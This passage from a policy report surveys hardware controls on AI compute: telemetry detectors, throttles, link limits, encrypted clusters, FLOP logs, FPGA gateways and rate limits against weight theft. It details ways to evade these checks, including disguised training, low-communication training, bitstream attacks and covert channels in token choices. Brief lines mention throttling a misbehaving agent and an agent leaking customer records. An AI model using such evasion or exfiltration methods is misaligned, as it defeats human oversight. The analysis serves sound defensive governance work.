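The first would require a way to read a model's intentions from its internal calculations, which researchers cannot yet do reliably. Existing detectors can only identify what kind of work a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained one on nine readings that Nvidia chips report every second, such as power, temperature and memory use. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then disguised training in 20 ways, for example by mixing it with ordinary use of a model. When the detector had not been trained on a disguise, it caught at least 90% of the training runs for 15 of the 20, but fewer than half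 for the hardest.

They suggest combining this kind of detector with throttles, which would make sense for chips that are allowed to run models but not train them. About 3% of permitted work would set off a false alarm. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that could mean slowing 3,000 of them by mistake, which is bad but much better than shutting them down. The detector would not catch an agent that misuses its access, because sending customer records to a thief takes the same kind of computation as sending them to the accounts department.

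The readings can also be false because they pass through software that the chip's operator controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* looks for signals that an inspector could use without trusting the chip or its host. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of an H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

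Their hardest case was an operator who trained only a small set of added weights and ran the model normally in between. A detector trained on several other disguises caught this between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule to flag the brief dip in power when the weights change raised that to at least 98%. The disguises they tested reduced the operator's training speed by 28–69%.

A throttle could cause errors in the detector that triggers it. When Gargiulo and Kulp slowed training to disguise it, a detector trained only on ordinary recordings caught 74–92% of cases, and one also trained on other disguises caught them all. Slowing the chip from within might change the signals similarly, so a detector would need training on throttled chips before anyone relied on it to decide when to restore full speed.

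A chip doesn't need its own detector if the order to slow down comes from outside, and Forzani's kill switch could deliver that order. Since an owner could disconnect the sender, the chip might instead run slowly by default and speed up only while it keeps receiving signed permission, as with a licence.

NVIDIA rejects comparisons between a GPU kill switch and a phone's remote-wipe feature, because phone owners choose to use that feature and control it themselves. A throttle could meet part of this objection if the chip's owner controlled it and used it to slow a misbehaving agent, but it would then offer no protection against the owner.

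No matter who can trigger a slowdown, nearly all of the delay before it starts would come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. An owner could avoid that delay by starting untrusted agents on throttled chips and raising the chips' speed as the agents proved reliable. Every task would take longer at first, but the owner would not need a detector to start the slowdown.

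## Can limits on single chips restrain a cluster of thousands?

A developer can get around most limits on a single chip by using more chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, so a regulator could limit the links between them instead. But researchers have learned to train models with far less communication, and a link limit would have to be thousands of times stricter to stop these newer methods than to stop ordinary training.

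### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually split a large training run in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism divides the work of a single layer among chips, which need the fastest links because they exchange results many times in each training step. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips different layers, and each group passes its results to the next. Data parallelism gives each group a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. After every step, the groups average their gradients, which are used to update the model's weights, so that the copies stay identical.

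Each weight has its own gradient, so this averaging moves a lot of data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates the traffic for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, its gradients come to about 810 GB. Meta trained the model in pods of 128 H100s, with a step every 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send 131 GB/s and receive as much. That is about 1 GB/s per chip, and a limit just under that would begin to slow an ordinary run of this kind.

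A pod that only runs the model receives and sends text, which needs at most about 85 kilobytes per second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much communication between pods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents limits on chip-to-chip networking as a more targeted alternative to denying people chips altogether, but warns that these limits could also affect other kinds of work.

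### Fixed sets and allow-lists

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the "fixed set", a pod of chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to anything outside. The chips would check for altered firmware or extra chips and stop working if they found any. The *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* suggests selling chips in fixed sets to enforce export rules. Because of such rules, Nvidia has already sold a chip with slower links, the H800, but did not confine it to a pod.

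O'Gara and colleagues point out that broken chips are a practical problem for fixed sets. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the rate in Meta's Llama 3 run at one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have a failure about every 16 days. Some failures would require a new chip, which the pod would need a secure way to accept.

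An adjustable cap avoids this with an allow-list. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data only with approved partners, up to a maximum number that a regulator can change. Replacing a chip then requires updating the list. But an attacker who could forge the regulator's instructions could raise the cap.

Limiting how many other chips each chip can exchange data with directly also doesn't limit the size of the cluster. If every chip can connect to eight others, data can still pass from chip to chip across thousands of them. Network cards and switches detect only the devices directly connected to them, so something else has to track the whole cluster.

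Both designs could leak. Chips might pass data through the ordinary processors in their servers, though more slowly than over their own links. An attacker could also tamper with a few chips and use them as bridges between pods. This would take much less work than breaking the controls on every chip, because each pod has to send out only its averaged gradients.

### Encrypted clusters

FlexHEG, the design that puts a guarantee processor beside each accelerator, would control who can read the data instead of who can receive it. Petrie and Aarne describe how its devices would form a cluster:

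1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor picks out its own recipients from this plan.
3. It gets their public keys, either from an outside authority that must approve the connections or from a table stored on the device. The authority can also set limits on bandwidth or time.
4. It generates a random key for encrypting everything its accelerator sends.
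5. It encrypts this key separately for each recipient and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the key and use it to read the incoming data.

A chip outside the plan could intercept the data but not read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. One weakness is that each device uses the same key for all its recipients, so an attacker who broke into one device could read the data from every device that sends to it, and perhaps forge messages from them.

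Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose a maximum cluster size in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. By default, a chip would exchange data with others only at very low speed. When a user asked a group of chips to form a fast cluster, the chips' guarantee processors would check that every chip had the same membership list and that the group's total FLOP/s was below a threshold. Because every processor would check the full list, nobody could extend the cluster through a chain of partner chips.

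The rule would limit the average speed of traffic out of the cluster over several days, so a user could still load data quickly at the start and collect results at the end. It would exempt backups that only the same cluster can decrypt, and work that a regulator has signed, such as running a model known to be safe.

Petrie and colleagues see this as a minimal rule. Clusters below the threshold would be exempt from all other rules, and owners might have a permanent right to fall back on the minimal rule if later rules became too strict. The threshold would have to be low enough that nobody could complete a dangerous training run by combining many exempt clusters, and how low depends on how well training works over slow links. Setting it below the size of clusters that people can already build from uncontrolled chips would achieve little.

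### Counting each operation once

To add up the work that many chips do on one training run, Petrie and Aarne would attach a record to all the data that passes between the chips:

1. Each accelerator is off for long enough to lose anything in its memory, then starts again.
2. Its guarantee processor creates a new session ID and sets that ID's count to zero.
3. Every message to another accelerator begins with the sender's full log, which lists each source that contributed to its data and the FLOP that source had performed.
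4. The receiver adds any new sources to its own log. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The total computation behind any result is the sum of the counts in the log. If chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, the total behind the returned result is 3,000 FLOP.

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
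| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

The total is 3,000. If each chip kept only a single running total, B would report 3,000 to A, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting A's work twice.

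The log needs about 28 bytes per accelerator, so a cluster of a million accelerators would need a log of roughly 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training. Once the total reached the cap, the guarantee processors could block any further work on the model.

Nobody has built this system. It rests on several assumptions, including that the guarantee processor can get an accurate count from its own accelerator, which is difficult for the same reasons as in any single-chip meter. A chip sending a long message might also keep computing after the log has gone out and include the later results in the same message. Petrie and Aarne would therefore add an allowance for this extra work to the log in advance and stop the message if the chip exceeded the allowance.

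Data from outside the cluster is a bigger problem. A developer could reset the count to zero by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips, and loading the model again as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect incoming data and sign a statement that humans produced it. Alternatively, the system could delay large amounts of new data. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ FLOP would need about ten runs and would spend more than two years waiting between them. The system could admit small amounts of unexplained data immediately, but would have to keep a record of them so that a developer could not bring in a model piece by piece.

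The log also leaves out work that never produces a message. It would count a thousand attempts at a problem if one chip generated them and sent them to another chip, which discarded the bad ones. But if the first chip discarded them itself and sent nothing, the work would not be recorded anywhere outside that chip.

### Training with less communication

Link limits rely on the assumption that copies of a model must synchronise after every step. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) relaxes this assumption. Each pod trains its own copy for many steps, then the pods average their changes and all continue from the result. Pods that synchronise every 500 steps communicate 500 times less often.

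Developers can also compress what they send. A pod might send only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits each, and add whatever it left out to its next update. Newer versions of DiLoCo send the model in parts while training continues, so the chips don't have to wait.

These methods have worked on increasingly large models. In the original DiLoCo experiments, a model with 150 million parameters matched ordinary training while synchronising only every 500 steps. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reports a test using four copies of a model with 1.1 billion parameters, where communication took only 6.9% of the training time. The resulting model was slightly worse than an ordinarily trained one when the copies synchronised every 125 steps, and worse still at every 500.

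The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B (2026), used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 72.7 billion parameters. According to Rahman, its developers compressed updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. The model matched Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B despite training on much less text.

### How strict would a link limit have to be?

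Take a model with a trillion parameters and pods of 256 chips, and suppose each chip may send 1 GB/s out of its pod. At two bytes per parameter, a full update is 2 TB. The pod can send 256 GB/s, so the update takes

2,000 GB / 256 GB/s ≈ 8 seconds.

If a training step takes six seconds and the pods spend 8 seconds synchronising after each one, the run takes more than twice as long as it would without synchronising. If they synchronise every 100 steps, or about every ten minutes, they lose only about 1% of their time, and at every 500 steps they lose less than 0.3%. A limit of 1 GB/s per chip would hardly affect a run that synchronised this rarely.

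Compressing the update a hundredfold reduces it to 20 GB. If the chips keep training while they send it, they have ten minutes, so each chip needs about 130 KB/s. The 1 GB/s limit would have to be nearly 8,000 times stricter to slow this run.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes a similar calculation for Llama 3 and proposes, as an illustration, a limit of one megabit per second for a pod of 128 chips, or about 1 KB/s per chip. This limit would make even low-communication training roughly a hundred times slower, while leaving slightly more bandwidth than the pod needs for text. It would also slow pipeline parallelism. A developer who spread the layers of a very deep model over 128 such pods could process about 12 tokens per second, or perhaps 1,250 with heavy compression, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's run.

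Under this limit, loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days, so the plan includes a physical switch that occasionally restores full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Developers could synchronise during these full-speed periods, but at six seconds per step they would have to train for nearly 29,000 steps in between, far more than the 500 in the DiLoCo experiments. Pods that generate images or video might need an exemption. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden transmitters, because a link as fast as a 5G phone's would be enough for distributed training. One suggestion is to put each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

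### Training over the internet

A limit on links inside registered data centres does not apply to chips hidden elsewhere. Rahman, who works at the same institute as Scher, tested the draft treaty's rule that anyone may keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, without monitoring. He simulated a developer who spreads a run across many such sites, connected by ordinary broadband at 100 megabits per second (Mbps). The 16 chips at each site share that connection, so each gets about 0.8 MB/s, less than a thousandth of the 1 GB/s limit.

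In simulations, a developer training for up to two years could exceed the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with two sites and $1.6 million of hardware. Exceeding the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would take 34 sites and $31 million, and exceeding the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53 would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. Nobody has trained a model at so many sites.

The speed of the connection makes a large difference to the cost, as Rahman's estimates for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP show.

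| Connection per site | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Mbps | 16 | $13 million |
| 300 Mbps | 23 | $19 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | $31 million |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

At 10 Mbps, a site with 16 chips has about 80 KB/s per chip, close to the rate at which the limit began to matter in the trillion-parameter example. A limit that strict would be expensive to evade, but Rahman doubts that governments could impose it through internet providers. The average US household can already upload at 57 Mbps, and a developer with hundreds of thousands of dollars of chips at each site can afford a faster connection.

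A limit built into the chip, unlike one in a data centre's cables, would apply wherever the chip went, but it could not restrict chips already sold.

Delaying the traffic instead would achieve little if the clusters synchronise infrequently. A five-second delay is less than 1% of a ten-minute interval between synchronisations, and Rahman found that ordinary internet latency had no significant effect. Petrie and Aarne suggest that holding incoming data for a few seconds might stop developers from combining clusters, which makes sense if the clusters synchronise at every step.

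### What is still hard at frontier scale

Averaging becomes less effective as the number of copies grows. Each copy trains on different text, so the copies diverge, and the average of two good models can be worse than either. In Rahman's simulation, this is usually the main source of waste. At 100 Mbps, the 34-site run is worth only 37% as much as the same computation in one data centre. Larger models lose less from averaging but are harder to fit into small sites.

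Memory is another obstacle. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 GB, too little to train a frontier-sized model efficiently, so the developer has to train a smaller one for much longer than is ideal. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model no better than one from a well-designed run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre. The run would pass the legal threshold, but the model would be much less capable than expected for 10²⁶ FLOP. The run would also need tens of trillions of tokens of distinct text, more than developers have so far collected from the open web.

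The simulator's estimates become less reliable at this scale. Rahman based its main efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B gives the estimates some support at larger model sizes, but it used about 1/200 of the computation of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Splitting one model across several sites would ease the memory problem, but this approach is especially uncertain and, under pessimistic assumptions, roughly halves the useful computation at 2,000 sites.

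Most of these problems are much smaller for a developer with a few large pods. A pod of 256 H100s at 40% of peak speed performs about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so 16 pods could complete 10²⁶ operations in about two years, before allowing for losses. Sixteen copies is within the range that researchers have tested. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) reports that splitting a run usually adds very little computation, except with many sites, little memory and slow links. But it uses Rahman's simulator, so it isn't independent confirmation.

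Large companies may adopt these methods for ordinary commercial reasons, since the electricity available at a single site is limited. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, which judged it feasible to train one model across 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. A regulator therefore could not assume that a company with pods in many places was trying to evade a rule.

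### Running many copies

Link limits restrict running models much less than training them. Copies that serve different users don't need to synchronise, so a company could run a million of them in separate pods with no fast connection between them. Copies that need to cooperate can do so in text. At 17 bits per token, 10,000 agents each writing 100 tokens per second would produce about 2 MB/s in total, less than the 12.5 MB/s that a 100 Mbps connection carries.

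A limit could affect models too large for one pod. The largest Llama 3 model needs about 810 GB in 16-bit form, more than eight H100s can hold. But storing the weights in 4 bits cuts this to about 200 GB, which fits on a pod of four. A regulator who wanted to block large models this way would have to keep shrinking the pods as compression improved, which would also slow permitted work.

The difference between training and running a model is also becoming less clear. Reinforcement learning and the use of AI to write training data consist largely of running a model, which separate pods can do with little communication between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that link limits might no longer slow training much if this work came to account for most of the compute used in training.

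### Why raise the cost of evasion?

Defenders of link limits can accept that some developers would get around them, because doing so is expensive and raises the risk of detection. Rahman finds that, at 100 Mbps, spreading a run of 10²⁵ FLOP across small sites costs about three times as much as doing it in one place. The developer has to buy more chips, rent more buildings and employ more people, any of whom might report the project. A longer run also gives investigators more time to find it.

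The traffic would probably not reveal the sites. Rahman calculates that each site would need less than 40 Mbps, and a developer could encrypt this traffic and disguise it as ordinary internet use. Ansari notes that programs that recognise AI training become less accurate when developers spread the training across several cloud providers.

Rahman therefore puts more trust in tracking chips and rewarding whistleblowers. He would also limit how much memory anyone may keep unregistered. Under the draft treaty, 50 A100s count as slightly less than 16 H100s because they are slower, but they have 4,000 GB of memory, three times as much. A memory limit would close this gap and force developers to use smaller models or more sites.

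*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* similarly recommends fixed sets only alongside measures that track or limit total computation. FlexHEG's log would be one such measure, since it follows a model no matter how slowly the data moves. But it works only on chips that have a guarantee processor, and a developer training in secret would look for chips without one.

Link limits are more promising in data centres where inspectors are already allowed. Inspectors can check cables and switches without seeing a company's code, data or model weights, and operators could fit the equipment to existing chips in less than two years. A government that left the agreement could restore full speed almost as easily by changing the cables back.

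## What can an FPGA or other device outside the chip enforce?

A device outside an AI chip can limit the chip's work by controlling the data that goes in and out of it. The device can block data, slow it down or hold it temporarily. The chip itself needs no changes, so an operator could add the device to machines already in use, and a company or government could build it without the chipmaker's help. The device can also be much simpler than an AI chip. Its designers could publish the whole design and let parties who distrust each other inspect it, which a chipmaker is unlikely to do with its main product.

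But an attacker can also remove an added device more easily than circuits inside the chip. Petrie and Aarne hope to prevent such removal in FlexHEG by enclosing the accelerator and the guarantee processor that checks it in a single secure enclosure.

### A processor on the data path

Where the guarantee processor connects determines what it can enforce. It could read the accelerator's memory from a spare expansion slot in the server. But the readings would pass through several other components, and a skilled attacker might make one of them return false data. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode also blocks outside devices from reading the memory. Even with accurate readings, a processor in that slot would have no direct control over the data.

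Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. The interlock can enforce a rule by withholding them, because the accelerator can't compute without them. The interlock's designers don't need to know how the accelerator works inside, which makes it easier to adapt to chips from different makers. The guarantee processor could also spot-check the accelerator by repeating a sample of its calculations. Keeping up with one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

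The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) suggested an early version of the idea, in which a program's instructions would have to pass through a compliance processor before the main processor could load them. It set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In *flexHEG* (2025), a recorded talk, the AI alignment researcher David Dalrymple explained that the original design used a separate processor so that the team could demonstrate it with an existing Nvidia chip. In future chips, the compliance processor could be part of the main chip. It would block any program it had not checked, and it could receive new rules as often as every ten minutes. Dalrymple suggested that the rules might include speed limits on running models, or a fixed worldwide number of tradable permits for advanced agents.

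These are still designs. The FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power use from outside but does not control its data.

### Replacing the network card

An interlock has to handle more data the closer it is to the chip. An H100's connection to the wider network carries less than a twentieth as much data as its link to memory, so Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outsiders to modify. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card processes up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second and has its own programmable processors and encryption circuits. Amazon fits its own network cards to Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and its Nitro cards already enforce separation between customers who share a machine.

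Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing a trustworthy guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, within a wider project costing $10 million to $100 million. If the processor proved easy to integrate with existing hardware, deployment could follow in two to four years. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for chipmakers to build it in. The large cloud companies would also have to cooperate, and they already have systems for managing and encrypting traffic that would be expensive to replace.

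### A gateway at the edge of the building

A device at a data centre's outside connection could cover every chip in the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a "Secure Gateway Device" for checking that an operator is not using a data centre for undeclared work. They would place it just inside the point where the data centre adds and removes internet encryption, so that it handles readable data. Outgoing traffic would go through these steps:

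1. The gateway overwrites any part of a packet's header that could carry a hidden message. It uses random numbers that devices belonging to the operator and the inspector generate jointly, so neither side can choose them.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the operator cannot send signals through their timing.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
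4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching original data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks that the hashes agree.

The first step matters because even a trivial choice can carry information. For example, each internet connection has a port number, and someone who made 1,000 connections per second, choosing port 5000 or 5001 for each, could send about 10 MB of hidden data a day.

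The inspector can check a random sample of records rather than all of them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if an operator misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The operator can also check the inspector's equipment. An optical splitter, a passive part that diverts some of the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. Neither side therefore has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

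This scheme is meant to detect violations after they happen. But all traffic must pass through the gateway, so a modified version could delay or block it. A passive tap, which copies traffic with a splitter, cannot do either.

By April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had tested the gateway only as a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits per second. They expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Even large data centres would not need much equipment. In a separate note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that 200,000 chips serving text to users would send out about 600 gigabits per second. If the real traffic were a hundred times greater, the gateways would need about 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers, which would cost $885,000, or about 0.01% of the cost of a large AI data centre.

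### Why use an FPGA?

Several companies already sell FPGA devices that do similar jobs. The German stock exchange uses dozens of Arista's FPGA taps to copy and timestamp trading traffic, because regulators need a complete record that traders cannot alter. The German company Infodas makes an FPGA network card approved for classified German, EU and NATO networks. For AI clusters, a press release from AI Infra Summit (2026) advertises an FPGA card called DYNANIC that carries up to two streams of 400 Gb/s in each direction. None of these products limits AI, but they show that FPGAs can handle the necessary speeds.

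| Device | Purpose | Use of FPGAs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG guarantee processor | Check and control an accelerator's data | One option | Design |
| Secure Gateway Device | Clean, delay and fingerprint a data centre's traffic | FPGAs or network cards | Design, simulated in software |
| WADJET | Approve each job for a small accelerator | Yes | Working prototype |
| Arista 7130 | Copy and timestamp trading traffic | Yes | Product |
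| Infodas SDoT | Protect classified networks | Yes | Product |
| DYNANIC | Connect AI servers | Yes | Advertised product |

An ordinary processor divides its time between tasks, so the time it takes to handle a packet varies. A circuit on an FPGA can handle every packet in the same number of clock cycles, which suits a device that has to release data on an exact schedule. An FPGA can also process many packets at once. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one hashing circuit can process about 34 Gb/s, so twelve in parallel could keep up with a 400 Gb/s link. The twelve circuits would take up 13% of an FPGA that costs about $4,000.

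If the design is public, auditors can also generate the bitstream themselves and check that it matches the file on the device. They would need the same software and settings, and they would still have to trust the software, because FPGA makers usually keep its inner workings secret. Sabotage at the factory is harder to target with an FPGA than with an ordinary chip, because the manufacturer does not know which circuit the FPGA will hold. Infodas, for example, configures its FPGAs in a secure facility after manufacture.

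This flexibility makes FPGAs much less efficient than fixed chips. *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) found that circuits built only from an FPGA's general-purpose logic took up about 35 times as much silicon as fixed versions, ran three to four times slower and used about 14 times as much power. Modern FPGAs include fixed blocks for common functions, which narrows the gap.

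The extra cost hardly matters at the edge of a building, where one device serves thousands of chips. But putting a $5,000 FPGA beside each of 200,000 accelerators would cost $1 billion, about 11% of the $9.3 billion that Cankaya gives as the cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would accept a cost increase of 1–2% normally and 5% if regulations required it. It would be sensible to develop the device on FPGAs, then move the finished circuit to a fixed chip if every accelerator needed its own device.

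### Who can reprogram it?

Loading a new bitstream can easily fix flaws in an FPGA's circuit, but it can also be used to attack the limit. Most FPGAs lose their circuit when the power goes off and reload it from a separate memory chip, so an attacker with access to that chip could try to replace the bitstream.

Manufacturers protect the bitstream in two ways. Encryption keeps the design secret, because only an FPGA with the right key can read the file. Authentication uses a digital signature or a secret key to let the FPGA check that the file comes from an approved source and has not been changed. An enforcement device with a public design needs authentication but has little need for encryption.

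In 2020, Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar broke both protections on Xilinx's widely used 7-Series FPGAs by exploiting a flaw known as Starbleed, which they described in *The Unpatchable Silicon*. A 7-Series FPGA decrypts the bitstream with a key stored on the chip, then checks it for changes with a second key inside the encrypted bitstream. However, it starts carrying out the bitstream's commands before finishing the check.

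The encryption method let the researchers change a command in a predictable way without knowing the key. They made the FPGA copy 32 bits of the decrypted file into a register that kept its contents after a reset. The check then failed and the FPGA reset itself, but the researchers could still read the register. By repeating this, they recovered the whole file, including the second key, within hours. They could then create altered bitstreams that passed the check.

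Xilinx could not repair chips it had already sold, because the flaw was in the fixed circuits that load the bitstream. An attacker needs access to the FPGA's configuration port, which is a serious obstacle for a remote hacker but not for the machine's owner, whom the limit may be meant to restrain.

Xilinx's newer UltraScale+ FPGAs, including the $4,000 model in Cankaya and colleagues' estimate, do not have the Starbleed flaw. But *JustSTART* (2024), by Ender and another group of colleagues, describes a different way around the signature check on these FPGAs. An enforcement device should therefore not depend only on the FPGA's own protection. A separate security chip could check the bitstream before the FPGA loads it, with both chips and the memory inside the secure enclosure.

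Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same checks on three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. If the three were FPGAs from different families, an attacker would need to break into two of them. Petrie and Aarne would also require several organisations to sign each update, so that no single organisation could change the rules. The designers could instead prevent all updates, but then they could not repair mistakes in their own circuit.

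### How much memory does a delay need?

A device that delays traffic has to store everything that arrives in the meantime:

buffer = data rate × delay.

A 400 Gb/s link carries 50 GB/s.

| Delay on a full 400 Gb/s link | Buffer |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 50 MB |
| 1 second | 50 GB |
| 1 minute | 3 TB |

A mid-range FPGA has only a few megabytes of memory on the chip, so even the shortest of these delays would need separate memory chips. Those chips would have to take in 50 GB and send out 50 GB every second.

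Text needs far less storage. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4 KB, so a million waiting answers would fit in 4 GB. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips might produce 200 million tokens per second. Services often send each token in its own message with about 200 bytes of formatting, which brings the total to 40 GB/s. Holding a minute of that output would take 2.4 TB, or about 48 GB without the formatting. Even a very large service could therefore delay its answers with little storage.

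The device would have to delay complete answers instead of individual packets. If a packet takes a minute to arrive, the sending computer usually treats it as lost and resends it. The device could avoid this by confirming receipt of the answer and forwarding it when the minute is up.

Delaying traffic between chips takes much more buffer memory. The H100's top rate between neighbouring chips is 900 GB/s, so a one-second delay could require a 900 GB buffer, more than eleven times the chip's own memory. The chips would probably send less than that, because they would spend most of their time waiting for each other's data.

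The waiting is an even bigger problem than the memory. Suppose a model has 100 layers and is split across several chips that exchange results twice per layer. A delay of one millisecond per exchange adds 200 milliseconds to every token. A model that normally writes 100 tokens per second would write fewer than five. A regulator could use such a delay to cripple large models, but it would have no effect on a model small enough to run on one chip.

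### How long would it take to steal a model?

Limiting the rate of a port is simpler than delaying its traffic, because the sender can wait and the device needs little memory. Rate limiting may not need an FPGA. An old network port that runs at 10 megabits per second cannot pass more than 1.25 MB/s, whatever the software on either side does.

The main use of such a limit is to protect model weights from theft. If a port passes 1 MB/s and the weights take up 1 TB, copying them out takes

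1,000,000 MB / 1 MB/s = 1,000,000 seconds,

or more than 11 days, even if the thief uses the whole connection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends a hardware limit of this kind as a hard cap that still holds when other defences fail to detect the theft. Anthropic already limits outgoing data to protect its models, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which also suggests letting a message out only if it answers a request that came in.

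A thief could compress the weights before copying them out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work suggesting that compression to about one bit per weight is feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterward. If the original file uses 16 bits per weight, 1 TB shrinks to 62.5 GB and takes about 17 hours to copy. The limit therefore has to be based on how small a thief could make the model.

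The port also has to be fast enough for honest users. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 chips produces about 385,000 tokens per second, which comes to 96 MB/s with the usual formatting. A port that fast would let out 1 TB in less than three hours. But a token without formatting needs only about 17 bits, so the same text would need 0.82 MB/s and fit through the 1 MB/s port. The operator could add the formatting on the other side.

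Compression could allow an even stricter limit, because text compresses much better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes that the most capable models send out only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the user. Images and video would need a much higher limit.

A port slow enough to protect weights would not slow an AI agent. At 17 bits per token, a 1 MB/s port carries about 470,000 tokens per second, while a person reads about five. Holding one agent to human reading speed would require a limit nearly 100,000 times lower.

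### What the device would miss

A device outside the chip cannot control work that never leaves the chip. A model may generate 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it sends a short answer, and a gateway would delay or count only the answer. Traffic between accelerators in the same server also bypasses the network card, and in Nvidia's newest systems a rack of 72 chips communicates over internal copper links. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod without its traffic passing through a tap on the pod's outside links.

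Taps deeper in the network would cover more of this work. Cankaya proposes putting splitters on all the optical links between groups of chips and recording a random 0.01% of the traffic, at a cost of about $25,000 per 256 chips. Copper links are harder to tap because a splitter cannot copy an electrical signal, so the tap would need help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tapping the links of individual chips as very difficult. It also suggests checking that most of a cluster's memory holds known data at a given moment, which would leave little room for a hidden model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses power sensors like Gargiulo and Kulp's to check an operator's declared work. All of these methods can reveal hidden work, but stopping it would require another mechanism.

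The gateway makes it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but some valuable results are very short, such as a 256-bit encryption key. An operator could fake hardware failures and encode a message in the exact points at which answers break off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 200,000 chips in a data centre could send about 1,000 bits a day this way without making failures look unusually common.

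Encryption hides the content of traffic but not its size or timing. A device can therefore still delay encrypted data or limit its rate, but it cannot distinguish a routine message from an order to transfer money. The operator usually has the keys and could give them to an inspector later, which helps with audits but is too late to block a message. With a trusted execution environment, even the operator may not have the keys. Nvidia is extending this protection to more of its hardware, which protects customers' privacy but could make gateways less useful.

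Readable text can also hide data in the choice between plausible next words. Repeating the model's work exposes most attempts to do this, but small differences in rounding between runs still leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would let 200,000 chips at full capacity leak a 1 TB model in less than three days. They expect software that gives identical results on every run to close most of this gap. A strict rate limit also helps, because hidden data counts toward the limit like any other data.

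None of these controls affects data that leaves by another route. An operator could install a second cable or a radio transmitter, or send signals through the power line. A fingernail-sized memory card can hold 1 TB, so a port that would take 11 days to pass a model's weights offers no protection if someone can copy them onto a card and carry it out.

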